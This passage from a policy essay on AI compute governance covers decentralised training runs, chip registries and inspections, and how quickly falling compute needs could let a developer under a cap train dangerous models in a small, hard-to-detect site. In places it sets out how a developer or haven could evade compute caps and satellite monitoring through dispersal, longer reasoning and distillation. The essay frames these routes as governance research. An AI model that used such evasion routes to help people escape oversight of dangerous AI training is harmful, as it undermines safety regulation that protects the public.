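Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025, using answers from more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the dispersed training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

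This weakness in the case for large sites will matter more as reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training. But the developer needs a good model to start reinforcement learning from, and producing one from scratch still takes a great deal of ordinary training.

### Will dispersed runs catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

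More recent evidence points to slower growth. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024. That is growth of a little over fivefold a year, hardly faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the twentyfold rate is unlikely to last because it started from very small projects.

Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is assembling enough chips, since engineers keep finding ways to reduce communication. It considers earlier projects that pooled many people's computers, including Folding@home and bitcoin mining. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. An AI project with that much effective computing power could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The money invested in bitcoin mining would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of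 about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The comparisons with Folding@home and bitcoin mining are not forecasts of how much compute decentralised training will gather. Much of Folding@home's hardware would be unsuitable for training a large language model, and bitcoin miners joined because mining paid them directly. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

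This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a frontier haven. But training Covenant-72B already took almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Epoch AI warns that decentralised projects limit which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. Rahman (2026) also warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could spread out their hardware to escape rules written for large clusters.

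The known runs provide little evidence about whether anyone could keep such a project secret. Covenant's organisers publicly recruited strangers and then published the model. Such projects show how well dispersed training works when nobody is trying to stop it.

### More chips and more people

Dispersal makes satellites less useful, but a dispersed project still needs chips. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips will stay relevant for this reason, and Andersson Lipcsey and Negele likewise stress that distributed training doesn't create new chips. If anything, a dispersed project needs more of them. With Epoch AI's sixfold overhead, it would take 600,000 H100s to match what 100,000 could do in one cluster. That is nearly as many as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

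A chip registry would therefore catch some projects that satellites would miss, since it lists chips wherever they are. It would work best for enforcing the loosest caps, because a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs hundreds of thousands of H100s, and inspectors with a complete registry could hardly overlook that many missing chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred, which fit in one ordinary-looking building, so dispersing them gives a developer little extra protection. Dispersal makes the most difference under higher caps, where a single site would be easy to see.

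More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and delivery records. Suppose the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of discovering any given site in a year. With 20 sites, the chance that they discover at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, if the risks are independent. The risk at each small site may well be lower than at a large one, so the authorities' real advantage is uncertain.

Finding one site helps most if it leads to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this is likely. Under its proposed agreement, the United States and China could order inspections of random or suspected sites, and evidence at one site might expose the whole network. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That is probably too confident, since nobody has tested these methods against a determined opponent and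 MIRI is defending its own proposal. A haven outside the agreement could also refuse inspections.

Rahman recommends a wider set of countermeasures, including tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and looking for suspicious spending. Most of these can start outside the haven. A chip seller has records of its customers even if the host government doesn't ask for them, and an engineer can report a secret project after leaving the country.

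The technical tools for monitoring the chips are less ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, counts cloud companies' billing records as usable now. Software that classifies what a cluster is doing has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when users weren't trying to deceive it. It becomes less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers.

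A meter inside each chip that counted its operations would address dispersed training more directly, because the count wouldn't depend on where the chip was. Ansari cites estimates that such a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chips already in circulation would have no meter, so governments would still need to know who had bought them.

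## How long before falling compute needs cancel the advantage of size?

A compute cap limits operations, but people worry about the finished model's abilities, and the compute needed for any given ability falls every year. A model that takes a site of several hundred megawatts to train today may in a few years need only a building that could pass for a supermarket. By the newest estimates, which are very uncertain, this could happen in less than two years. A haven that wanted the best AI in the world would still need an enormous site.

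Three trends reduce the advantage of size. Developers find better training methods, so they reach the same capability with fewer operations. Chip designers get more operations out of each watt. Developers also replace some of the training with other methods, such as letting the finished model reason for longer or training on a stronger model's answers.

Better chips make it easier to break a compute cap without being seen, but better training methods are a worse problem because they can eventually let a developer who obeys the cap build the models it was meant to prevent.

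### Better training methods

The older figure of about 3× a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some later stages of training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability score fell by a factor of about 6 each year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one score per model, then assumed that the score C depends on training compute F as C = k log F + b. Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168).

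The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone implies a rate of 4× a year and the third implies 20×, and nobody knows why they differ. Including statistical error, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it finds the least compute that had produced a model that good, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on most tests.

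The results for single levels of capability vary widely, however, from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models may score well because their developers optimized for the tests, and that reasoning models get part of their scores from extra compute at run time. He also suspected that two wasteful early models had inflated the rate. Dropping both lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, so that last objection mostly fails. MIRI's guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

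Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates, finds the evidence poor, and settles on an efficiency gain of about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. That seems too large to come from better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data.

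Ten seems a reasonable central figure, then, but anyone who plans around it should also have a plan for three.

### Better chips

Estimates for chips agree much more closely, since a chip's data sheet lists its speed and power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that operations per watt improve by roughly 40 per cent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds an improvement of 34 per cent a year for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 25 to 43 per cent.

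A higher figure is possible if developers also switch to shorter numbers. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) calculates that the energy data-centre chips use per operation has fallen by 31 per cent a year with 16-bit numbers, which gives about 1.45 times as many operations per watt each year. With the shortest numbers each chip can handle, it has fallen by 42 per cent a year, which gives about 1.7 times as many. Developers get the second rate only if they can train on such imprecise numbers without spoiling the model.

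A haven benefits from better chips only if it can buy them. If suppliers cut it off, the power it needs per operation stays the same. It would still get most of the new training methods, because researchers publish many of them.

### Doing less training and more of something else

A model can often make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer usually makes up for a training run about 100 times smaller. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer can make up for a training run 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

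A developer who wanted the abilities of a 10^27 FLOP model might train one with 10^25 FLOP and make up the difference by using more compute for each answer. Training would then take about 4 megawatts for 90 days instead of 420 megawatts. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations, one that used a thousand times as many would occupy an H100 for about 40 minutes, assuming the chip ran as efficiently as it does in training. The 3,200 chips that trained the model could then produce about 110,000 answers a day, which would be far too few for a company with a hundred million customers but plenty for a group that wanted help with one weapon.

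Longer reasoning moves compute from training to use, so it doesn't always help someone avoid detection. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model needs a lot of run-time compute to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors may already be watching those.

The other substitute is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute.

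But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps a haven catch up with less compute but does much less for a developer who wants to go beyond existing models. If a cap took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model, a haven would have no such model to distill. If the cap came later, a haven might need only a copy of the model or an account with the company that runs it.

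Neither substitute has a measured yearly rate. The closest figure is an estimate in Epoch AI's review that the first reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10×. Multiplying that gain by the yearly rates for training methods would count some of it twice, because MIRI's data include reasoning models and probably distilled ones.

### From 420 megawatts to 10

A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 420 megawatts today. Analysts can't reliably recognise a data centre from above if it uses less than about 10 megawatts. The power needed for the same capability therefore has to fall by a factor of 42 to reach that threshold. If it falls by a factor of r every year, this takes ln 42 / ln r years.

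At the old rate of 3× a year, better training methods would cancel the advantage of size in 3.4 years. If chips also improve by 1.6× a year, a rate between the two in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, the combined rate is 4.8× a year and the time falls to 2.4 years. The table repeats the calculation with newer rates for training methods and the more usual 1.4× for chips.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 10 MW, same chips | Years to reach 10 MW, chips improving 1.4× a year |
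|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20× | MIRI's best guess | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Chips matter less when training methods improve faster. If they improve 10× a year, cutting a haven off from new chips would delay it by only about two and a half months in this calculation, though it would also stop the haven from growing.

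A developer who spread the training run over a year and used 8-bit numbers would get down to 10 megawatts sooner. That run would need about 52 megawatts today. If compute needs fall 10× a year and chips also improve, it would need only 10 megawatts in seven or eight months.

These figures apply to dangerous abilities only if the compute needed for them falls at the same rate as the compute needed for a given test score, which nobody has shown. A model can be good at exam questions and bad at the long, messy work a real attack would involve.

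Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. To keep blocking a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP in about three years if compute needs fall 10× a year, or in a little over six if they fall 3× a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 0.4 megawatts. Barnett expects compute-based regulation to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. At 10× a year, one H100 could train a model with that same capability in 90 days after about five and a half years. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long.

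### The frontier stays large

The main reply to this argument, made by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown in 2023, is that large developers can use better methods too. If a discovery cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth, 1,000 chips can do what used to take 10,000, but 100,000 chips can do what used to take a million. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes better algorithms as having the same effect as more hardware. The biggest developers therefore stay ahead and normally reach each new capability first.

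So far, AI developers have used the savings from falling compute needs to build better models, and their sites have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing 5× a year. The power of the largest data centre has been doubling every ten months.

The next table starts with a 420-megawatt site. Two columns show how much power the same capability would need later if chips improve by 1.4× a year. The last column shows how large the site would become if it grew as fast as the record has.

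| Years from now | Same capability, methods improving 3× a year | Same capability, methods improving 10× a year | Site that grows with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 MW | 420 MW | 420 MW |
| 1 | 100 MW | 30 MW | 960 MW |
| 2 | 24 MW | 2 MW | 2,200 MW |
| 3 | 6 MW | 0.2 MW | 5,100 MW |

Which column matters depends on what the cap is for. A government that fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead cares about the most capable systems. If everyone else keeps scaling up, a haven can't take the lead with a small building, and satellites will still detect the sites that could.

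The middle columns are the relevant ones for someone who fears that a model will teach a novice to make a deadly virus. The virus would be just as deadly if a larger company had a better model by then, though that company may have used its model to develop a vaccine. Pilz, Heim and Brown hoped for something like this. They proposed that large developers, who would usually find dangerous capabilities first, should warn governments so that they could prepare. In the example, the warning would come about 17 months before the capability fits into a 10-megawatt site if compute needs fall 10× a year, and about 31 months before if they fall 3× a year.

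The higher estimates are probably the right ones to use for a fixed danger. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Its 20× estimate is for catch-up, which benefits from distillation and from knowing that the capability is possible.

The reply also depends on the largest developers continuing to grow, which a worldwide cap would prevent. Under a strict cap, a haven could take the lead with only a small site. The reply therefore works best for rules that let the largest developers keep growing under supervision, and worst for a halt.

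### Would progress slow under a cap?

The rates above come from a period in which developers used more compute every year. If that growth caused much of the progress in methods, a cap would slow that progress as well as the growth in compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer the best evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and together they cut compute needs by less than a factor of ten. The main exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Its advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

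Extrapolating to the larger models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from two changes that help more at larger scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers under a compute cap couldn't get the gains that appear only in bigger runs. They might not even discover them, since an idea that helps at 10^27 FLOP can look useless at 10^24.

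I would put only moderate weight on this.

The largest transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves by several orders of magnitude. They also didn't run experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks is behind much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence against the view that progress depends on scale. A cap on compute also wouldn't take away methods that developers already have.

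AI systems that do AI research could have the opposite effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a world with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, in which AI takes over a growing share of the research. Progress speeds up only if AI learns to do new research tasks fast enough and each chip also does more research on the tasks AI can already do. The second condition is only narrowly met. Tadepalli estimates that the research done per chip grows by about 2.5× a year (range about 1.5× to 7.5×). Each doubling of research effort then yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 needed for progress to be self-reinforcing.

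Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments. A cap would restrict that compute, so acceleration should be less likely under a cap than in the simulations. It could still happen if the cap let people run existing AI models as researchers.

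Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments would also have to restrict research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could regularly interview the relatively few people who can advance the frontier of AI, but restricting human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work the question of how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute needs.

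A haven for research would be harder to police than a haven for training because it would need only offices and a modest number of chips, and the methods it developed could be emailed abroad. A cap would probably slow progress somewhat, but perhaps not enough. Even if compute needs only halved each year, today's 420-megawatt run would fit into 10 megawatts in five and a half years.

### The uranium precedent

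Nuclear inspectors have already seen a large, energy-intensive technology give way to a compact one. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and bomb makers typically want about 90 per cent. The early nuclear powers mostly enriched it by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The plants were huge and used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each unit of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment.

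Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, need only about 50 kilowatt-hours for the same work. A small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, and that governments could therefore no longer rely on export controls to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

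Detection became harder but was still possible. Iran built its Fordow centrifuge plant inside a mountain near Qom, but Western intelligence agencies learned of it, and the American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, before it had begun to enrich uranium.

The comparison with centrifuges understates how well chip supply can be controlled. A country with a decent engineering industry can make a basic centrifuge but not a frontier AI chip, so export controls should work for longer against compute havens, at least until the havens need so few chips that smugglers can easily supply them.

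In other ways, the comparison with uranium enrichment is too hopeful. Replacing gaseous diffusion with centrifuges cut the power needed for enrichment by a factor of about 50, but the change took decades, and the United States closed its last diffusion plant only in 2013. If the compute needed to train an equally capable AI model fell 10× a year, it would fall by the same factor in about 20 months and then keep falling. The amount of enriched uranium in a bomb has also stayed within a fairly narrow range, so inspectors know how much missing material should worry them. No one knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

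Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied any number of times. Inspectors who find a secret centrifuge plant can seal it and account for what it has produced, but Barnett calls verifying that a developer has deleted every copy of a model an unsolved problem.
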